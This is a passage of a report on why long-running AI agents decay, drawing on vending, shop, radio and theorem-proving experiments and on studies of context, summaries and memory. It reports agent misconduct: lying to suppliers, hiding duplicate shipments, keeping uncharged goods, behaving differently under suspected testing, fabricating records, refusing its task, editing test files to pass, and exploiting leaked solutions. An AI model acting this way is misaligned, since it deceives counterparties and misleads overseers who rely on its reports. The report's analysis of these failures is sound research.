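In the 2025 experiment, every model made far fewer tool calls per day after about day 120. In the newer experiment, Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use tools at a steady rate all year, with "no signs of performance degradation". So a model can run for several thousand messages without the collapse that was normal in early 2025.

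The finding covers only the models at the top of the table, which would exclude any model that failed partway through the run. A steady rate of tool use is also limited evidence, because an agent could stay active while its orders got worse. The bank balance isn't a reliable check on this, because in the later months an agent has more cash, known suppliers and tested prices, any of which could hide a decline in judgement. To detect a decline, a tester could copy the business on day 300, give the copy to a fresh session with the same notes, and compare the two sessions' decisions over the next month.

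### Why the bank balance is not a measure of coherence

Good bargaining, like good memory, raises the balance. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. It told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. If an agent sold 10,000 cans in a year, the lower price would save it $3,500, more than the gap between the second and third models in the table.

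Opus 5.5 lied about the $1.00 price. It had asked its existing supplier for that price, and the supplier had refused. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote in its notes that its standing policy was to hide them. Grok's behavior met the definition used for coherence because it recorded a rule and followed it.

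Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up, because models often misremember prices. A false price in an email may be dishonesty or a memory error, and both can increase the balance. Models don't need to lie to score well, though. GPT-6 Astra came first, and the company never found it lying.

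*AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark with vending machines at several sites, scores separate parts of the operation and tracks them over time, because it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeded. Whatever the scoring rule, a model in a simulation may act differently if it suspects a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in Vending-Bench 2.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same business with real goods and customers. *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small refrigerated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. It kept notes because the full history would not have fitted in its context window.

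The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost, sold them at a loss, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff and so qualified for the 25 per cent staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. That reversal was a failure of coherence, but most of the other mistakes were poor business decisions, and Anthropic attributes many of them to inadequate tools and to the model's training to be helpful. Nothing in the results suggests that running for a month made the decisions worse.

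The strangest episode, which lasted less than a day, began on 31 March, when Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone at Andon Labs called Sarah, who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius wrote that it had signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model couldn't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

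Claudius returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting, also invented, at which security had explained that someone had altered it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or how the model recovered. The recovery shouldn't reassure an operator much, because it involved a false entry in the agent's own records.

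Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius gained a web browser, reminders, software for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It still needed a person to approve purchases. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London.

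Anthropic says introducing procedures was one of the changes that helped most. When a customer requested a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its price quotes rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, was added as chief executive but was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they congratulated each other on an achievement lasting 12 hours and 47 minutes. Firmer instructions eventually stopped this. Anthropic observes that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared its blind spots, which would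 explain why Seymour was a poor check on Claudius.

Claudius remained easy to fool. It nearly signed a contract for onion futures, which US law forbids. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive. The improvement is real, but its cause is hard to identify because the model, tools, instructions and staff all changed. Anthropic notes that its employees, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which made the shop easier to run.

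### Four radio stations

*We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 13 May 2026) describes Andon FM, a group of four internet stations, each run by a different company's model. The agents had far fewer natural signals than an agent running a shop, where the shelves empty and the money runs out. Each received $20, tools for buying songs, searching the news and posting on social media, and an instruction to "develop your own radio personality and turn a profit". They were also told to assume that the broadcast would go on indefinitely, and for months they had almost no listeners.

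Claude's station, Thinking Frequencies, produced the clearest breakdown. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that the presenter talked about labour unions, strikes and work-life balance, and then about its own working conditions. On the morning of 4 March the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, announced "I'm going to stop here." In the transcript, which forum user CaptDust copied from Andon Labs' post, it went on to say that it was not tired and the task was not hard, but it wanted to be honest about what was happening. It told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and directed them to immigration charities.

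Andon Labs tried to keep the station on air by sending Claude automatic messages of encouragement. Claude treated these as orders from an authority and became more defiant. The station also went through a spiritual phase, much like the night-time exchanges between Claudius and Seymour. In April, Andon Labs moved the station to Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder reports that it was apparently more stable afterwards.

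Thousands of listeners arrived after the public launch on 14 May. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, summarises an update that Andon Labs published on 7 July. The table draws on that summary for both periods, and also on The Decoder for the earlier one.

| Station | Before the launch | After the launch | Hours heard | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies (Claude) | Unions, politics, an attempt to quit, a spiritual phase | Warmer, often acknowledging individual listeners | 11,200 | $2,662 |
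| Backlink Broadcast (Gemini) | Began as the best presenter, then sank into jargon | Changed language at listeners' request and once played a Nazi marching song | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| OpenAIR (GPT) | Restrained | Still restrained, with less response to listeners | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok and Roll Radio (Grok) | Low-quality loops, with reasoning mixed into the broadcast | Mentioned a person who had paid $1 as a major sponsor 131 times | 2,400 | $505 |

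Andon Labs eventually paused Grok's station because its output had deteriorated badly. GPT's station stayed the steadiest but came third for both listening and revenue, so here too steadiness did not ensure success. The four agents earned about $5,700 between them and managed it without much foresight. Shimabukuro notes that they tended to spend it quickly on more songs.

Andon FM is good evidence that models can drift into repetition or refusal when they run for months with an open-ended goal, but it can't show how much of this came from the length of the run. Claude's station became calmer after a change of model, and then an audience arrived, so its recovery has at least two possible explanations. Each company's model also ran only one station. Andon Labs could easily have run a fresh-session control on 4 March by starting a second copy of Haiku 4.5 with the same instructions and no history,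 and checking whether it also tried to quit.

### Proofs that took days

Some agents have worked coherently for days on much harder problems. Formalising a proof means rewriting it, often in a programming language called Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, "largely autonomously". It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

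*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the 11 days in more detail. Dozens of agents did the work under a researcher's direction, generating about 6 billion output tokens. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform called Prove2Me, which stored the project as a graph, solved this. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and any other could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents didn't overwrite one another's work.

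Anthropic then repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work. A lead agent and 999 others received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and a general-purpose database for claiming tasks and sharing notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. The result shows that agents can organise a large project themselves, although 59 of the 60 statements they were given were intermediate milestones, and they also had 47 lemmas that the first project had already proved.

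Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, set out to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents began with a blueprint of the proof, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. The blueprint couldn't settle everything, because the published mathematics contained mistakes. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the project had to depart from the published mathematics, including a flawed argument for which the formal proof takes another route.

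These projects stayed coherent for days, but neither shows that a single agent did, because the work was spread over many agents and files. An individual agent could go badly wrong without much effect on the result. Companies also chose to announce these successes, so a fairer estimate of reliability would need the number of similar projects that failed.

### Goals, feedback and people

| Run | Goal | How a mistake comes to light | What people did |
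|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, one simulated year | Largest possible bank balance | Failed orders, lost sales, complaints | Nothing during the run |
| Project Vend, months | Profit | The same, plus customers who may be joking or lying | Restocked shelves, approved purchases, intervened |
| Andon FM, months | A personality and a profit, with no end date | Hardly at all until listeners arrived | Changed a model, sent encouragement, paused a station |
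| Fermat's Last Theorem, 11 days | One exact statement | Lean rejects the proof | Gave direction |
| Finite simple groups, 24 days | One exact statement | Lean rejects the proof | Directed the agents throughout |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. If all 29,500 intermediate theorems in the Fermat project had been necessary and nobody had checked them, an agent that got 99.99 per cent of them right would have produced a sound proof only about 5 per cent of the time. If a checker catches every error and the agent can try again, mistakes take time but don't enter the finished proof. A step with reliability r then takes 1/r attempts on average, so H steps take about H/r. An agent that succeeded on only half its attempts would need about 59,000 of them, which is a lot of computation but possible.

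At the radio station, no test failed after a bad hour, and Claude's complaints about its working conditions became part of the station's history. The effect of encouragement suggests that the goal also matters. During the 28.7-hour proof, the harness sent the leading agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each urging it to continue, and the team finished. Similar messages to Claude's radio station made the problem worse. The leading agent still had a statement to prove, while Claude had only more broadcasting to do. In a faint parallel from the first Vending-Bench, removing the $2 daily fee did not increase GPT-4o mini's sales and left the model repeatedly waiting for the next day.

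The cases also differ in their models, harnesses and number of agents, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Still, model quality alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Martin describes the model behind the 11-day proof as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which made $5,422 on Vending-Bench 2, about a third of what GPT-6 Astra made. A checker is not enough by itself either. The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem were also written in Lean, but they failed until the agents had a reliable record of what remained to be done. Vending-Bench 2 is the main counterexample to the idea that a checker is necessary, because its best models keep working for a simulated year without anyone telling them whether a decision was sound.

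Human involvement is harder to compare because it served different purposes. Axiom's staff directed the agents' work, while Anthropic's employees often had to step in to protect Claudius from a customer. The 1,000-agent proof shows that agents can work without steering during a run if people have already specified the goal exactly and divided the route into milestones. The goal of running a shop can't be specified that way, and even Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, so people still have to make sure that it is the right statement.

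Ordinary work often contains steps that software can check just as strictly. The first Vending-Bench agents acted as if an expected delivery had arrived, when checking the inventory would have corrected them. The warehouse agent could make the same mistake with the supplier's four missing pumps. The harness could stop that mistake from leading to a booking by refusing to book a truck until the stock database showed that the pumps had arrived. No comparable check exists for whether the agent is right to keep the hospital's ten pumps in reserve while another customer waits.

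## Diagnosing decay from a history that grows, is summarised and is reused

An agent that runs for weeks builds up a long history. The harness can leave that history in the context, replace it with a summary, or store it in files and fetch parts when a task needs them. Each choice can make later work worse. When a fresh session outperforms an old one, the operator still has to find out how the history caused the decline, because different causes need different fixes.

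### Why more text can hurt even when it fits

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text when it produces the next token. In each of many parallel units, called heads, the model gives every token in the context a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head then averages the information held at all the tokens, using these weights. One token can gain weight only if others lose it.

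Suppose one token in the note about the hospital's pumps scores 8 higher than every other token. With 1,000 other tokens in the context, it gets 75 per cent of the attention weight. With 100,000, it gets 3 per cent, and its lead would have to grow to 12.6 to restore the original share. Training can teach some heads to give a single token a very large lead, so dilution makes long contexts harder to use but does not make failure inevitable.

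Similar passages do more damage than unrelated ones because their scores are closer to the right token's score. If the context also contains 20 tokens about pumps held for other customers, each scoring 1 less than the right token, that token gets at most 12 per cent of the weight, however short the context is.

Models also get little practice with very long histories. Few documents run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually start each attempt in a fresh context. A model may also accept more text than its usual limit. *Context Rot* (Chroma, 2025), for example, used a method that extends the usual 32,768-token limit of Qwen models to test them at up to 131,072 tokens. The size of a context window is therefore poor evidence of how well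 a model uses text near the limit.

### Looking things up and keeping track

Early research on long contexts mostly tested whether a model could find specific information. According to Mittal's summary, *Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that performance falls when the relevant information sits in the middle of a long input. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI, later tested 18 models with the same question and answer sentence, varying only the surrounding text. Accuracy fell as the text grew, but the position of the answer sentence made no notable difference. Adding sentences that resembled the answer also lowered accuracy. When the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one similar sentence, such as advice from a college professor, lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further.

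The best current models have nearly solved this kind of lookup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.3 per cent on a test of finding a particular one of eight similar items hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens of text. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8 per cent.

Models are much less reliable at work that depends on the whole history. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two kinds of such work. State tracking means working out the present situation from a starting point and a list of changes, such as how many coins are in each pile after many additions, removals and swaps. Pattern learning means using many examples to make a prediction, such as using a chess player's earlier games to predict their next move. At 512,000 tokens, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly perfect recall. Yet when tracking cups, coins or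 market orders, frontier models often did no better than naive strategies such as guessing.

The warehouse agent would be doing state tracking if it tried to work out the stock from a month of messages. The coin results don't isolate the effect of length, though, because a longer input also contains more changes to apply. The decline that Yen and colleagues found in pattern learning is better evidence of that effect, since extra examples should make prediction easier. They also told the models not to rely on code for state tracking, whereas a deployed agent can query the stock database.

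How much text a model can handle depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.4 accepts a million tokens, but in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) it began to lose accuracy on a test that involves tracking many items once documents passed 40,000 tokens. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several frontier models did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed when the questions became harder.

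A larger model may start from a higher level and still lose as much. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) tested small open models on making decisions from a list of events. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.96 with 16 events to 0.65 with 256, and a model half its size fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Another model, phi-4, denied 43 per cent of cases with 8 events and 94 per cent with 256, a change that an operator could easily mistake for caution.

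*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment on web-browsing agents. The agents completed 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks, but under 10 per cent when the same tasks came inside a longer history. Most of them lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, although the information they needed was still in the context.

### The same tasks in fresh and persistent sessions

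Froger and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the best test of whether newer agents still have this problem. They ran tasks from existing benchmarks both in fresh sessions and in a persistent one, where the conversation and the agent's files carried over from task to task. The tasks and grading were the same in both conditions, so the result on each late task could be compared with the result on the same task in a fresh session.

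Each GAIA2 sequence has up to 20 tasks in which a personal assistant searches or changes the email, calendar and contacts on a simulated phone. Each SWE-Bench Pro sequence has up to 40 tasks in which an agent resolves reported issues in real software. The harness restores the right version of the code before each coding task. Each model ran the GAIA2 sequences five times and the coding sequences three times, with a context window of 200,000 tokens. The table gives success rates as percentages.

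| Model | Tasks | Average, fresh | Average, persistent | Every run, fresh | Every run, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GAIA2 Search | 87.6 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GAIA2 Execution | 83.2 | 80.2 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA2 Search | 90.2 | 92.1 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA2 Execution | 70.9 | 68.2 | 47.4 | 33.7 |
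| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 53.8 | 53.6 | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | GAIA2 Search | 81.3 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | GAIA2 Execution | 70.1 | 63.8 | 38.9 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.4 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 30.5 |

Opus 4.6 lost an average of 1.7 percentage points across the three sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. The changes for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are all small enough to be chance. DeepSeek's losses are clear on Search and the coding tasks, but on Execution the uncertainty is larger than the loss. On GAIA2, Froger and colleagues found no clear relationship between a task's position in the sequence and how much its result changed. This suggests that, on GAIA2, having any history lowers performance, but performance doesn't decline steadily as the history grows.

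The share of tasks completed on every run fell in eight of the nine rows. GPT-5.4's average on Execution dropped by only 2.7 points, but the share of tasks it completed on all five runs dropped by 13.7 points. Differences between the histories could explain this, since fresh runs of a task all start from the same state, while each persistent run starts with its own earlier summaries, scripts and mistakes.

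GPT-5.4's persistent results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict each other. Froger and colleagues report that it solved 36.9 per cent of the tasks on all three runs and 60.2 per cent at least once, so its average can't exceed 52.4 per cent, but they give 53.6. This row is their main example of consistency falling while the average holds, so the Execution row is safer evidence for that point.

### Less work and more reuse

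All three models also did less work on each task in a persistent session, producing 20 to 60 per cent fewer output tokens. On GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the context was nearly full. Only output tokens fall, because the model has to read a longer history at every step of a persistent session.

Doing less work doesn't always make an agent's results worse. On the coding tasks, agents that had already seen a project inspected 24 to 32 per cent fewer files, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost almost no average accuracy by doing so. DeepSeek cut its inspection from about 42 turns per task to 18 and often committed early to broad changes. It then edited existing test files to fit those changes, doing so 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

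Reused files caused a different kind of error. In one GAIA2 sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130 records. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether 130 was still enough. Across 1,574 persistent runs with scripts of this type, runs with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, and runs that checked they had retrieved everything succeeded 86.7 per cent. The comparison doesn't adjust for the model or the task, so weaker models or harder tasks might account for some of the gap.

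A shared history can also raise scores for the wrong reason. Froger and colleagues excluded a pilot run in which a badly configured container left the official solutions in the project's hidden history. The agents learned to look there during the early tasks and reached 100 per cent success by the third. Agents working in fresh sessions never exploited the fault, because each reset erased what they had found.

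### Larger and smaller windows

Every model did worse when Froger and colleagues repeated the coding sequences with a window of a million tokens, and histories grew to about 900,000 tokens. Compared with fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points instead of 0.2, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 instead of 0.8, and DeepSeek lost 15.1 instead of 6.1. If summaries were the main problem, the larger window should have helped, because the harness summarised less often. In GPT-5.4's runs, it summarised at most once per project, compared with typically seven times with the smaller window.

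They also cut the window to 32,000 tokens on GAIA2, so the harness often had to summarise even within a fresh session. This lowered accuracy in fresh sessions by 2 to 12 points. In persistent sessions, GPT-5.4 fell from 92.1 to 84.4 per cent on Search, while Opus 4.6 rose from 86.2 to 88.4 and beat its own fresh sessions with the same small window. Opus had moved more of its work into Python scripts, which may have helped by keeping raw records out of the context. Two of the three models wrote more in persistent sessions than in fresh ones because they had to regenerate material that the summaries had dropped.

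Froger and colleagues infer that three effects compete: a long history is harder to use, a summary loses information, and an agent adapts to whatever history remains by reusing earlier findings and doing less new work. In the two coding tasks just before a summary, DeepSeek wrote 29 per cent as much as it did in fresh sessions. In the two tasks just after, it wrote 46 per cent as much, presumably because the summary had removed some of what it knew about the project. Success rates showed no clear change. The study doesn't separate the effects causally. Changing the window only reduces one effect while increasing another, so Froger and colleagues turned to training models inside persistent sessions.

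Mittal's finding that cutting the context steepens decay appears to contradict the million-token result. The tasks probably explain the difference. In Mittal's Ledger, an account balance depends on every earlier operation, so dropping old text can remove part of the answer. In *No Reset*, each task makes sense without the earlier ones, so most of the old text is clutter. Mittal's runs also stopped after 32 steps, long before they reached 900,000 tokens.

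A warehouse agent can drop the messages about an order that arrived last week, but it must keep the record of the hospital's claim on ten pumps. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between preserving relevant information and keeping the context short enough for reliable reasoning. Its results suggest that stronger agents can keep the raw history for longer.

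### What summaries leave out

The most visible sign of a failed summary is repeated work. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which the context budget didn't match the requested summary length, and 98.3 per cent of attempts at a full summary failed. The harness used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents redid work they had finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

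A summary can also be accurate and still omit something important. Suppose that at 18:00 on Monday the sales manager tells the warehouse agent not to give customers' names to anyone outside the company. At 21:00 a carrier asks for the names on Tuesday's deliveries to help its drivers. The agent declines and sends only postcodes. At 01:30 the context reaches its limit, and the harness asks the model to summarise the evening in a few lines:

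> 31 orders are ready for the 06:00 truck. Four pumps are still due from the supplier. Ten pumps are on hold for the hospital. The carrier wants delivery details for route planning; postcodes were sent at 21:00.

Every statement in the summary is true. At 03:10 the carrier asks again for the names. Nothing in the context now forbids sending them, and the summary makes the request look like an unfinished task, so the agent sends the list.

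In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often models break a rule after their context is compacted. Chen gave each of seven models a rule, a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was in the context. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a separate analysis, five models never broke a rule that survived in the summary, but broke 38 per cent of those that didn't. That analysis includes runs in which Chen deliberately interfered with the summary. A smaller check on compaction episodes alone gave 40 per cent.

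Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a ban on external email or a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing secret keys. Models learn the general norms in training, while a company's own policy may exist only in the context. Violations did not increase for rules in the system message, the standing text that many harnesses preserve during compaction. This placement would protect the warehouse's spending limit, but not the sales manager's Monday message.

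The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company policies 7 per cent of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 per cent after four rounds.

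These rates don't predict how often a typical agent will break a rule, because Chen made the summaries deliberately short and every scenario included a request that tested the missing rule. In real use, an agent might lose a rule and run for weeks before anyone asks it to do what the rule forbids, so the absence of violations is weak evidence that the agent still has its rules.

### How stored memory ages

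A harness can avoid repeated summaries by saving notes and keeping the old text searchable. OpenAI explains that compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed, so Codex now offers this option with GPT-6 Astra. With this approach, the agent has to find the right entry in a store that keeps growing.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems on simulated histories of 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. At intervals, they asked the systems for facts from earlier sessions, including some that had since changed. The table shows how four of the systems had aged by the last session when they used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. The middle column of results counts only facts that were still in memory.

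| Memory system | How it works | Facts lost from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Keeps all the text and retrieves passages that resemble the question | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | Turns conversations into separate entries and retrieves those | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Consolidating | Repeatedly rewrites one limited memory | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
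| Self-managed | Lets the model write and edit its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

Naive RAG never deletes anything, so lost facts can't explain its 37-point fall. As the store grows, it holds more entries that resemble the question, and these displace the right one in the search results. The warehouse agent might ask how many pumps the hospital has on hold and retrieve the figure for a clinic. In a test, the older gpt-4o-mini seldom declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. Its instructions were to give only a value, which discouraged it from admitting doubt.

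Outdated facts cause problems for much the same reason. If the hospital raises its hold from ten pumps to twelve, the old note resembles the question as closely as the new one does. Consolidation rarely returned an outdated value, because it overwrites old values, but it lost nearly all the facts that had never changed. The systems failed on questions that require the whole series of changes, such as how many times the hospital has revised its order, even when the full history was in the context.

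Self-managed notes look best in the table, but the result depends on the model, and the same system lost 76 per cent of its facts with gpt-4o-mini. Switching models can also cause losses. In the worst case, a Consolidating memory whose model Zhu and colleagues replaced partway through lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than one that kept Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout. A newer model can also keep fewer facts. With no replacement, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88 per cent of the facts in a Consolidating memory, while Haiku 4.5 lost 30 per cent. An operator who upgrades the warehouse agent's model should therefore check its notes as well as its next few decisions.

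Tests that use direct questions, such as "Which gym do I use?", underestimate all these problems because the question indicates what to search for. Zhu and colleagues found lower accuracy with requests that give no such cue, such as a request to draft an email to "my gym". Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

### Signs of this cause and how to confirm it

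Several signs suggest that an agent's history is causing its errors, but each can have a more ordinary explanation.

| Sign | Possible fault in the history | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats finished work | A summary dropped the record of it | The agent is checking work after a change |
| It breaks a rule soon after compaction | The rule is missing from the summary | Someone withdrew the rule |
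| It uses a value that was once correct | An outdated entry is still in memory | The database is out of date |
| It gives one customer's details for another | The search returned a similar entry | The order named the wrong customer |
| It checks less and its results vary more | It is relying on old scripts or assumptions | The tasks themselves vary more |
| It misses facts that are in its context | The context is too long or contains too many similar passages | The current task is harder |

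To confirm the cause, the operator can replay one failed decision. For the customer list, the operator saves the exact context from 03:10 and runs the step about 20 times against a copy of the warehouse's systems, then repeats the test with the sales manager's rule added to the summary. If the agent sends the names in 9 of the first 20 runs and in none of the second 20, the missing rule caused the failure. Chen ran this test on GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen restored it. The model also followed the rule when Chen left the original conversation uncompressed, so the conversation's length didn't cause the failures.

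Zhu and colleagues test stored memory by asking the agent the same questions under three conditions. The agent first uses its own memory and search. It then receives the right entries from its own memory, along with any competing ones, which rules out search failures. Finally, it receives the relevant passages from the original history. Suppose accuracy is 60 per cent in the first condition, 70 in the second and 95 in the third. Search failures then account for 10 points of error, and information that was never stored in usable form accounts for 25. The remaining 5 points come from questions the agent answered wrongly despite having the evidence.

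If the agent fails even though its context contains every fact it needs, the operator can test whether length alone could be the cause by giving those facts to a fresh session, then adding correct but unrelated text until the context is as long as the original. If accuracy falls to the old agent's level, length is enough to explain the failure. If it doesn't, the cause is something in the old history, possibly near-duplicate records, an assumption in an old script or the agent's own earlier errors.

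## Diagnosing decay from errors that cause further errors

An agent's mistakes stay in its history, where they can cause more mistakes in two ways. Suppose the warehouse agent writes in its notes that 46 pumps are free when only 36 are. It may then promise pumps that aren't available, even if it makes no new mistakes. This is a carried-over error, and a human clerk with a wrong ledger would have the same problem. The agent might also start making new mistakes on orders unrelated to pumps, because its context contains a record of careless work.

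The second effect is called self-conditioning. Training teaches a language model to predict how a text continues, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same ability is useful when a model has to pick up a format from a few examples in its instructions.

### Planting errors in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for self-conditioning with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The model received one word at a time and had to add its number to a running total. Almost every model got the first answer right. But by the fifteenth answer, Qwen3-32B, the best of the small and medium-sized models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

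Accuracy on individual answers also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Their measure therefore excluded errors carried over from earlier steps, while Mittal's accuracy per step included them.

To find out why accuracy fell, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on the hundredth answer. When all the earlier answers were correct, any remaining decline had to come from the length of the history. That decline shrank as models got larger, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at the hundredth answer. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell even in these large models, and it fell further as the share of errors rose, an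 effect called self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer were as accurate on the hundredth answer when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier totals, so they presumably recalculated the sum from the words. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Telling models to check their previous total first didn't remove it either. The Gemma models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic errors while checking.

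Deleting all but the most recent exchanges reduced self-conditioning, but this task suits that method unusually well because the latest total summarises everything before it. The method suits the warehouse agent less well, because its last message doesn't summarise what happened earlier in the night.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of agents. They judged that about 20 per cent of failures on general research questions, 33 per cent in online shopping and 48 per cent in simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody reran the failures with a corrected history. They also include cases that could equally be carried-over errors, such as an agent misjudging its progress because of its earlier output.

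### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model can also go wrong by guessing something the user hasn't told it yet. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into parts. In one problem, the model has to work out how much profit a man made on a house from its price, the cost of repairs and the rise in its value. In the split version, the user first asks about the profit and then supplies one fact per message. A model that answers after the second message has to invent the remaining facts.

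The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, with ten runs of each instruction. Scores averaged 39 per cent lower when the instruction arrived in pieces, so a model that scored 90 with the full instruction would typically score about 55. When the same pieces arrived together in a single message, scores were 95 per cent of those for the full instruction, so rewording explains little of the loss. Length also explains little of it, since most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens. The scoring favoured the split version, because a model could answer several times during a conversation and only its best answer counted.

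Laban and colleagues divide the loss into ability and reliability. They measure ability, which they call aptitude, as the score at the 90th percentile of the ten attempts, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent.

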